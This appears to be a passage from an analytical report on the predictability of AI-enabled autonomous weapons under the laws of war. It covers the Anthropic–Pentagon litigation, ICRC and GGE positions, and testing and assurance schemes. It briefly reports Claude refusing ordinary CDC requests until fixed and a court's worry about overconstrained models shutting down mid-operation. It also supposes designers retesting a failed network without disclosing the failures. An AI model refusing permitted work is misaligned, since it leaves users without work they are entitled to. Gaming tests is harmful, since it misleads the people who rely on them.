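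The random draw of words can explain why one finished language model behaves differently in two runs of the same scenario. Designers control that draw. Drinkall calls the outputs of language models inherently unpredictable and attributes this to randomness in training, but training ends before anyone uses the model, so it cannot explain differences between runs of the same model. Drinkall accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the unpredictability.

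### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute began in early 2026 over whether general-purpose models are fit for autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

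In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract wording made almost no progress on this use of AI.

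Amodei's claim is narrower than saying that deep learning makes weapons unpredictable. It concerns the reliability, not the predictability, of today's most advanced general-purpose models, and does not cover a small network trained to recognise launchers. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but the statement contains no error rates that others could check.

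The Pentagon's main argument, made by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. On this view, the disagreement was more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about any planned weapon.

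The Pentagon also cited unpredictability. Michael wrote that it would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases, get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, or stop working during an operation. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An army that relied on a model for planning would have good reason to worry about unforeseen refusals.

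On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In that case, Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model cannot change or degrade by itself, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This evidence answers the worry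 that the model would drift or that Anthropic would interfere with it during an operation, but the model as delivered could still refuse unexpectedly.

At a May hearing in the D.C. Circuit appeals court, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

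Both sides therefore cited the unpredictability of the same kind of model. Anthropic feared that Claude would make mistakes in an autonomous weapon, while the Pentagon feared it would fail to do what a commander needed. Both fears are reasonable, and testing for one problem would not settle whether the model had the other, because a model can refuse too often and still select wrong targets.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The litigation is about the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, so it is unlikely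 to settle how reliably a frontier model could select targets.

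## How much predictability the laws of war require

The courts in the Anthropic dispute had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, but the laws of war govern whether a commander may activate an autonomous weapon. Those laws set no minimum level of predictability. Lawyers derive a predictability requirement from two older rules, one banning indiscriminate weapons and the other banning indiscriminate attacks.

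### Two bans

The ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns a weapon's design. As the ICRC states it, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The rule is customary law, so it applies even to states that have not signed a particular treaty. Before an army adopts a weapon, reviewers apply the rule to the weapon's normal or expected uses.

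The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to each particular use of a weapon. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who fires it at random into a village breaks this rule. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who sets an autonomous weapon to attack a certain type of troop carrier in an area where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it too. Activating the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it would also be an indiscriminate attack, presumably even if it hit only troop carriers.

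*Out of the loop*, by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013), draws the same distinction between conceivable autonomous weapons that might be unlawful in themselves and those that might be unlawful only when someone misuses them. The United States has long held that the law does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such.

An attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon's design is not. In the earlier example, 51 per cent of a weapon's selections were wrong on land but only about 1 per cent at sea. Using it on land would surely be an indiscriminate attack. It is harder to tell whether the design is indiscriminate. The ICRC asks whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". This weapon fails that test if an army buys it for use on land and at sea, but it may pass if the army buys it only for the open sea.

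The International Court of Justice's 1996 wording seems more lenient. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the laws of war, quotes the court's ban on weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". A weapon that can tell warships from fishing boats falls outside this ban, even if it does badly on land. The article also notes that reviewers can approve a weapon with instructions on when and how to use it. Whether a design is approved therefore depends partly on which uses the army has written down, and approval protects civilians only if commanders keep to those uses.

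### Firing blind

The ICRC's case against opaque weapons can be set out in five steps:

1. An attacker must direct each attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the object, time or place of a strike, so she can meet this duty only by judging beforehand which strikes might occur.
3. To judge this, she has to be able to understand, predict or explain the weapon's output.
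4. If the design makes this impossible, using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".
5. A weapon that people can use only in this way is indiscriminate by nature.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third combines three different abilities, and the comparison with blind firing supports only one of them. Firing blind is wrong because the shooter cannot tell what he will hit. He does not need to be able to explain how the bullet flies, since a gunner can aim with a firing table without knowing anything about air resistance.

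The ICRC's wording leaves it unclear whether predictability alone would be enough. The body of its paper proposes banning weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain. Read literally, this would ban any weapon that fails one of the three tests, including a deep network that was predictable in its setting but that nobody could explain. The executive summary uses "or" instead, which could mean that the ban covers only weapons that fail all three. The word "sufficiently" is also open to interpretation. Treaty drafters would have to choose, but they may not get the chance soon. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November 2026 to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) reported with regret, so the ban remains a proposal.

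The ICRC's best argument for requiring some understanding of how a weapon works is the example of guided bombs. A soldier who knows that a bomb follows a laser beam also knows that smoke may block the beam. As with chloramphenicol, understanding helps show where a prediction fails, but testers can also learn some of this by trying the weapon in smoke, at night and against decoys. The ICRC's list of what users must understand includes the sensors, the target profile, the risk of error and the weapon's reaction to deception, and people can learn a lot about all of these without examining a network's weights.

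It is also unclear how sure the commander has to be. The ICRC writes that she must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. If she had to rule out every malfunction, no weapon with an error rate above zero could meet that standard, including the Phalanx. Elsewhere the ICRC is less strict. It asks her to account for reasonably foreseeable changes, and it would ban a use only if she could not be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack would not be indiscriminate.

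*Algorithmic fog of war* contains a similar tension. It endorses the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility of unforeseeable behaviour, but it also accepts that the law does not require perfect accuracy. These positions are compatible if the user must foresee how often and in what conditions the weapon will make mistakes, but not each individual mistake. The article urges states to consider what standard of reliability, perhaps a numerical one, they would accept for opaque AI, but neither it nor the ICRC proposes a number.

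### Weapons known only by probabilities

The ICRC also makes a claim that, on its broadest reading, would make such a number pointless. It argues that because users can predict a complex swarm only as a set of probabilities, a commander could hardly anticipate its effects, and that "such machine learning-based" weapons would therefore likely be indiscriminate by nature. The first edition of October 2025 and the edition of March 2026 use the same wording.

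The scope of the claim depends on what "such" refers to. It may refer only to swarms that use machine learning, since the passage opens with complex swarms. It could also refer to weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, which the previous paragraph ends with, or to every weapon that uses machine learning. The executive summary, which the ICRC added in March 2026, supports a narrower reading. Its example of an opaque weapon is one that machine learning can change after activation, and it says only that the lack of control over these weapons "potentially" makes them indiscriminate.

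Neither of the narrower readings covers a single munition with frozen weights. But the ICRC's reason is more general than its examples. If a swarm could be condemned just because people can predict its performance only as a set of probabilities, so could a frozen network and most of the weapons that armies already fire.

### The comparison with artillery

Artillery shells and unguided bombs are lawful even though their accuracy is only statistical. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that no weapon has ever been accurate 100 per cent of the time. People usually judge the reliability of artillery, bombs and missiles by how often they miss the aim point and by how much. The article also cites the lawyer William Fenrick's argument that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful, because only its overall performance counts.

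Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the point the gunner aimed at. In the simplest model, in which the misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the share that lands more than *r* metres away is:

(1/2)^((*r*/50)²)

| Distance from the aim point | Share of shells landing farther away |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 50% |
| 100 m | 6% |
| 150 m | 0.2% |
| 200 m | 0.0015% |

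A commander can direct a shell knowing only the probability distribution of where it will land. If she knows that almost no shells land more than 200 metres from the aim point, she can look at a map, see who lives within that distance and decide whether to fire.

The distribution also has to be narrow enough for the place where the weapon is used. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. At that range, the rockets could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. According to *Algorithmic fog of war*, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal in The Hague regarded the Orkan as an indiscriminate weapon because nobody could direct it at specific targets in the city. The tribunal knew roughly how widely the rockets could scatter, and it counted that spread against the weapon. Its reasons included the range as well as the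 rocket's characteristics, so a finding about a weapon may depend on how someone used it.

Some of an autonomous weapon's errors resemble a gun's. It may miss a launcher by a few metres when it dives, and its estimated position may be off by 30 metres. These errors form a known spread around a chosen place, so designers can allow for them with a buffer. The rate of false engagements is also a measured frequency, like the share of shells that land beyond 100 metres. So the ICRC cannot be right that a weapon is indiscriminate merely because its users know its performance as probabilities.

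But a false engagement can endanger civilians over a much wider area than a stray shell. The risk from a gun falls rapidly with distance from the aim point, so people a kilometre away are safe. A select function may wrongly output "engage" for a lorry anywhere in the ten-kilometre box, however far it is from the nearest launcher. The commander therefore has to check 100 square kilometres instead of a circle 400 metres across.

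It is also much worse for 1 per cent of a weapon's engagements to be false than for 1 per cent of a gun's shells to land at random in the box, because a false engagement always hits an object, while a stray shell usually hits the ground. Suppose 990 non-military objects stand at random places in the box and a shell destroys anything within 20 metres. A shell that landed at a random point would destroy 990 × π × 0.02² / 100 ≈ 0.012 of these objects on average, or about one for every 80 shells, whereas each of the select function's errors destroys one.

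The spread of a gun's shots is also more stable than a network's error rate. Gunners can calculate how range and wind affect the spread, and the enemy can do little to widen it, whereas unfamiliar terrain or decoys can sharply raise the network's error rate. Both weapons miss with some probability, but the commander has better grounds for trusting the estimate for the gun.

However, the comparison with artillery leaves out the person who chooses the aim point. In 1999, American bombs destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the American account, they landed where planners had aimed them, but the planners had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A fair comparison would count such mistakes along with the gun's misses, although armies seldom measure how often they occur. An army could then find that a select function selects the wrong kind of object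 less often than its own officers do. This would be a strong argument for the weapon, but the commander would still have a duty to foresee what it might attack.

Sensor-fused munitions are closer to autonomous weapons than shells are. They search for a vehicle as they fall and fire at it without further human input, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons of this kind from its ban. Among other conditions, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. The states that drafted the convention evidently did not think a weapon was indiscriminate just because a machine picked the object. But a falling submunition searches only a small patch of ground, so the gunner knows roughly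 which vehicles it could find, whereas a loitering munition may search a whole district.

### Two scholars on machine learning in weapons

Legal scholars disagree about whether deep learning should select targets. Hughes (2019), in *The Law of Armed Conflict Issues Created by Programming Automatic Target Recognition*, advises against using it for target recognition in fully autonomous weapons unless designers can make it explainable and able to understand the context of targeting decisions. He sees a significant risk that such weapons will select unlawful targets, and argues that they make it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to carry out their legal duties. But he accepts that an army could use deep learning lawfully in "some very narrow circumstances".

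That concession means his advice is stricter than the law as he describes it. If some uses are lawful, the ban on indiscriminate attacks already forbids the others, and armies can comply without giving up the technology. One might still support his advice if one doubts that armies that owned the weapons would use them only in those narrow circumstances.

Software need not understand context if people supply it, as a Phalanx crew does by switching the gun on only when missiles may be coming. Hughes (2020) generalises this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*. He argues that existing law can regulate autonomous weapons in most cases because people control them in four layers. Politicians decide whether to fight with them, procurement officials review and approve them, developers set how they recognise targets, and commanders decide how to use them in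 an attack. He thinks machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgements that the law requires, so people in these layers have to make them. The thesis concerns autonomous weapons in general, so it does not necessarily contradict his advice on deep learning. It suggests how people could deal with context before activating a weapon, if the setting is simple enough.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, takes the opposite view, even about weapons that keep learning during use, which are harder to defend. Hua adopts the lawyer Alan Schuller's test, under which a weapon can be lawful if its users can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war. They need to predict only the behaviour that matters for compliance, so the commander would not have to foresee, for example, the munition's route inside the box or which launcher it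 will reach first.

Hua proposes adding protective measures during design and testing. Testers should try a weapon in different terrain and weather and with different operators, because some operators trust a machine even when it is plainly failing, while others may overrule a surprising choice that would have harmed fewer civilians. Hua also argues that designers must program a weapon to make compliance as likely as possible if they feasibly can, even if the weapon is already reasonably predictable. Hua derives this duty from the existing obligation to take constant care to spare civilians.

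The standard is more convincing than Hua's case that learning weapons could meet it. Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little, because many learning systems already maximise a score. However, a score for sparing civilians is useful only if the weapon can recognise civilians, which is the hard part. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at Go by playing against itself. War lacks Go's exact rules and the undisputed winner after every game. A weapon that keeps learning also changes after its users have predicted its behaviour, so a frozen network could meet Hua's standard more easily than the weapons Hua defends.

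The two positions are closest on a frozen network that selects warships on the open sea. It could pass Schuller's test if its measured error rate holds there, and its use may well fall within Hughes's narrow circumstances, although his advice would still rule it out. The positions are much further apart when the network selects targets in towns, where Hughes's doubts about context are most serious. Hua rejects a general ban there too and wants lawyers to examine each case.

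### Objects that are military by nature

To reduce the difficulty, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Under the law, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hotel contributes by use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge may contribute by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, partly because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded can become protected from attack within seconds.

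This restriction makes a weapon easier to predict because the target's legal status is likely to last from activation to strike. A launcher, for example, normally remains a launcher for the whole mission. Suppose instead that the targets are civilian lorries the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops, and that one in ten returns to civilian use every hour. After forty minutes, about 7 per cent of the lorries that were lawful targets at activation have become civilian again. Even a network that recognised every lorry perfectly would be wrong about the status of that 7 per cent. Better training could not reduce this error, but shortening the mission to ten minutes would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

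Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by an enemy submarine's signature, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that attacks utility trucks used by soldiers. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature also helps testers, who can label a picture of a launcher without finding out how it was being used that day, and so can measure an error rate that has some legal meaning.

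According to the ICRC, militaries already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, so the restriction would change little today. It would matter more for new loitering munitions that search for vehicles on land.

Even so, the ICRC claims only that the status of such objects is less variable, and captured or burnt-out launchers remain a problem. A launcher that is certainly a lawful target may still stand next to a block of flats. The law also forbids attacks that are likely to cause excessive harm to civilians, and the commander can't predict that harm without knowing who is near the launcher.

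For this reason, the ICRC also wants to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. The box in the earlier example, with its barn, tractor and parked lorry, would then be off limits even to a weapon that used no deep learning.

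## Assurances that could be required of designers

Rules could require designers to show how a weapon behaves, and under what conditions, before an army fields it. The ICRC's limits on place, time and target would mostly bind commanders instead. States have drafted some requirements for designers in the GGE, but these are less precise than an engineer would need.

### What the GGE drafted and adopted

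GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Most of the technical detail was in measures that states "should" take. They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter", and test it, including in realistic simulations. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "including" means that this also covers changes made without learning. For example, a swarm arguably changes its own mission parameters if a hand-written rule lowers the threshold for a minute after each reported launcher, even though no weight changes.

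The GGE adopted its final set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for diplomats a week later, according to a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that IHL applies, set out related prohibitions, and require control and human judgement. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few states had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

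One of the deleted paragraphs directly concerned manufacturers. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair deleted it the day before adoption because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties.

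The adopted definition also affects what an assurance would have to cover. As the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that the combination doing this in a network of sensors and weapons may change with the circumstances. A loitering munition tested with its own camera might receive targets from another unit's radar, and its measured error rate would then be of little use. Designers would therefore have to state which combination they tested.

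### "Adequately" predictable

The December draft does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", but all four ideas were in the text by the last week of talks. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, had asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this. The United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently". Ukraine, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the existing wording, which Ukraine's delegate called common sense because any responsible user of such a weapon wants it to be reliable and predictable. The United States and Russia gave their first reactions to the revised draft the next day, and neither mentioned the qualifier. The American delegate mainly wanted the text to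 state existing law accurately, and the Russian delegate asked for more fine-tuning.

The states that wanted a qualifier had a good reason, since without one the text might seem to require that a weapon never behave unexpectedly. But "adequately" is a weak standard unless the text also specifies what the predictability must be adequate for. Australia's delegate came closest to specifying this, arguing that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its effects comply with IHL.

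Two observers, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested relying less on the labels. They argued that a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already requires predictability, and that the text could state the substance of each term where it applied. Rain Liivoja reaches a similar conclusion in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to the abstract, the GGE repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, and any future instrument should set out what predictability requires.

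That work will continue for at least two more years. On 21 November the Review Conference gave the GGE a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

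### American policy and legal reviews

In the meantime, national policies can require assurances. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that the Pentagon has had a formal policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The policy, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

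A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems from this review, including supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive covers both target selection and navigation, but it sets no maximum error rate and no limit on the size of the area where a weapon can operate. It is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

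Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

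A lawyer conducting an Article 36 review of a loitering munition with a deep network can't tell from the design alone whether its use would be lawful. That depends on how often the munition selects the wrong object over farmland, in fog or after a software update, and designers' assurances would supply evidence of these error rates.

### How civil aviation treats learned software

Civil aviation regulators have worked on a similar problem for longer. They generally ask that a failure that could destroy an airliner have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion test hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish such reliability for software by testing it.

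Regulators therefore also examine how engineers made the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and show tests for each one. This method fails for a deep network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain".

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that partly fills this gap by applying similar discipline to the data. Designers define the conditions in which the network will operate, then show that the training and test data are complete and representative of those conditions. They keep the test data separate and verify the trained network again on the computer that will run it in the aircraft. The guidance covers only networks whose weights stay fixed after approval. The American regulator's 2024 roadmap similarly separates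 "learned" systems from "learning" ones. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard for learned aviation software in 2019.

The aviation model has two gaps when applied to weapons. EASA's guidance addressed systems that assist people or work alongside them. It left more autonomous systems for later, and an autonomous weapon would be one of those. Aviation rules also assume that no one is deliberately altering the surroundings, such as runway markings, to mislead the network. Even so, the method of stating the conditions first and then collecting evidence for them suits both target selection and navigation.

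### A declared operating envelope

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which designers have tested a weapon and an army has approved it. For the munition's select function, it might cover farmland and desert between April and September, in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility, at heights of 200 to 400 metres, with one model of camera and a list of launcher types. For the navigate function, it would include the maximum wind speed and the longest time the weapon may fly without a reliable position.

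Evidence for an envelope requires testing each combination of conditions, which soon becomes expensive. Four types of terrain, five of weather, three of light and three bands of height make 180 combinations. If designers spread 3,000 trials evenly over them and see no false flags, each combination gets about 17 trials, enough to show only that its rate of false flags is below about 16 per cent. Running 3,000 trials for every combination would take 540,000 in total. Designers can reduce this number by grouping combinations that give similar results or by declaring a smaller envelope. An envelope of one terrain, one height band, daylight and two kinds of weather would need only 6,000 trials. A rule that required evidence for the whole envelope would therefore discourage designers from declaring "all weather, all terrain".

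At the GGE, the drafters had deleted the word "variable" before "environments", and Utrecht University's delegate warned that the text would then allow tests in a narrow range of environments unlike those of actual use. The delegate proposed "representative and anticipated" instead. The ICRC had also suggested a reference to representativeness, and Mexico was ready to accept it. This wording is better than a demand for varied tests, because tests in many irrelevant landscapes would not help a commander who is about to send the weapon over farmland.

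An envelope can still omit the condition that matters. If nobody has noticed that the network relies on concrete to recognise launchers, the envelope will list weather and terrain but not the surface under the vehicle. Enemies also change their equipment after the tests, so an envelope needs an expiry date, or a rule that it lapses when intelligence reports a new kind of camouflage or decoy.

### A maximum rate of false engagements

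Weapons treaties have used reliability figures before. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the convention under which the GGE meets, allows no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup mechanism, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. A similar rule for select functions might require designers to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 0.1 per cent of non-military objects in the envelope trigger "engage".

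Designers can promise an error rate per object or, after testing whole missions, a rate per mission in a stated setting. The commander or her staff would then use the per-object rate and the number of objects in her area to work out how many false engagements to expect. Designers cannot promise that 99 per cent of engagements will be correct, because that percentage depends on how many launchers and lorries are in the area.

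A test with no errors allowed is the cheapest way to show a low rate, but it also fails many good weapons. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few errors:

| Trials | False flags allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% | If it is 0.05% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 10,520 | 5 | more than 99% | 57% | 5% |

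All three tests protect the public equally against a weapon whose true rate is at the limit. The longest test is much fairer to a maker whose weapon is ten times better than the limit, but it costs three and a half times as much as the shortest.

The protection disappears if designers can repeat a failed test without disclosing the failure. Suppose a network with a true rate of 0.1 per cent fails the test, and its designers retrain it without improving it and test it again with new trials. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51 per cent. The rule would have to require designers to register every test before it starts and report the failures.

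Test figures can also prove wrong in war, as they did for the M85, an Israeli cluster submunition that contains no deep learning. It has a mechanism meant to destroy it if it does not explode on impact. Its users and makers had reported failure rates of around 1 per cent or less, but Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and estimated a rate of about 10 per cent. The states that adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 chose design features that anyone with a sample can inspect, such as the number of submunitions, rather than a maximum failure rate. Because test figures can be wrong in war, a false-engagement rate would need checking against wartime records.

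### Refusal outside the envelope

A designer could also promise that the weapon will not engage when conditions fall outside its envelope. Ordinary code can enforce this for anything the weapon measures directly, such as its height, the date, the time since activation or the age of its last reliable position. Testers can check the code by setting each quantity just inside and then just outside its limit.

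Designers can promise less about what the camera captures. In the published tests on everyday photographs, methods that flag unfamiliar pictures missed more than half of them, so it would be too much to promise that the weapon will decline to engage every unfamiliar vehicle. A more honest assurance would state how often, in tests, the weapon declines to engage listed kinds of unfamiliar object and how often it declines needlessly on familiar ones. The testers should choose the unfamiliar objects without telling the designers, who might otherwise train the network on them.

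The designers must also specify what happens when the weapon does not engage a target, because a munition that then falls, still armed, into a village endangers the people there. Under the December draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

An enemy who learns which conditions stop a weapon from attacking can cheaply create them as a defence, for example by burning tyres around a launcher until visibility drops below the limit. Commanders who lose many missions this way will want to override the restriction. Designers could make the weapon require a senior officer's code for each override and record its use, but they cannot stop an army from removing the feature altogether.

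### An independent boundary monitor

For the navigate function, designers can give a much more exact assurance, that the weapon will stay inside the boundary loaded before launch as long as its position error stays below a stated number of metres. To support the claim about the boundary, engineers can prove a short program correct and measure speed, wind and delay. To show that the position error stays below the limit, they have to test the position sensors, including under jamming and spoofing. Civil aviation already has a template for the boundary program in ASTM's standard F3269, which describes how to build a simple monitor that limits what a complex, unproven function can do to an aircraft.

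Designers should report separate figures for the two halves, because a combined figure could look good on the strength of the proof even if the sensor were weak. "Independent" also needs a definition. At a minimum, the monitor should have its own processor and power supply and at least one source of position data that the autopilot does not use.

The same device can enforce a time limit and a maximum number of strikes, which turns two more items from the December draft into engineering requirements. The device gives no protection if an army sets a boundary 200 kilometres wide.

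This assurance fits learned software best because it still holds if the steering policy changes, as long as the aircraft flies the same way and the monitor stays the same.

### Frozen weights and fresh review

Designers of either function could promise that the weapon's weights will not change after approval. They can show this with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. Reviewers record the hash of the network they approved, and technicians compare it with the hash of the network in each weapon before launch. The check takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

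A network with the same weights can still behave differently if something around it changes. Conn and colleagues point out that an error or unexpected result in one component of a weapon may have a domino effect on others. A new camera, a different processor or an update to the program that sharpens the pictures can alter the network's inputs or arithmetic. The hash should therefore cover all the software, and the review should list the hardware.

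Armies will want to update their weapons, and it is difficult to decide which updates require a new review. The December draft called for one when a change has a "significant impact" on target selection or anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair used this word in the revised draft. Under either word, small changes could add up to a large one without a new review. If ten updates each raise the rate of false flags by a fifth, which someone might call immaterial, the final rate is about six times the original. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one they fully reviewed instead of the last one in service.

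A full review of every update might take longer than the enemy needs to change its camouflage. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer of medical devices submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make to machine-learning software and the tests each change must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An army could similarly agree in advance that engineers may add pictures of new camouflage to the training data if the retrained network then passes a set of trials. The trials must use fresh test pictures each time, or engineers will gradually fit the network to them.

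### Records for investigation

Records can show, after a false engagement has happened, whether it came from the select function, the navigate function or the commander's orders. Utrecht University's delegate proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. For the munition, such a log would hold the boundary, the target category, the threshold, the software's hash, the estimated positions, and the picture and score that led to each "engage". Testers can check the log by replaying its pictures through a copy of the network. If the scores differ from those in the log, the log is incomplete.

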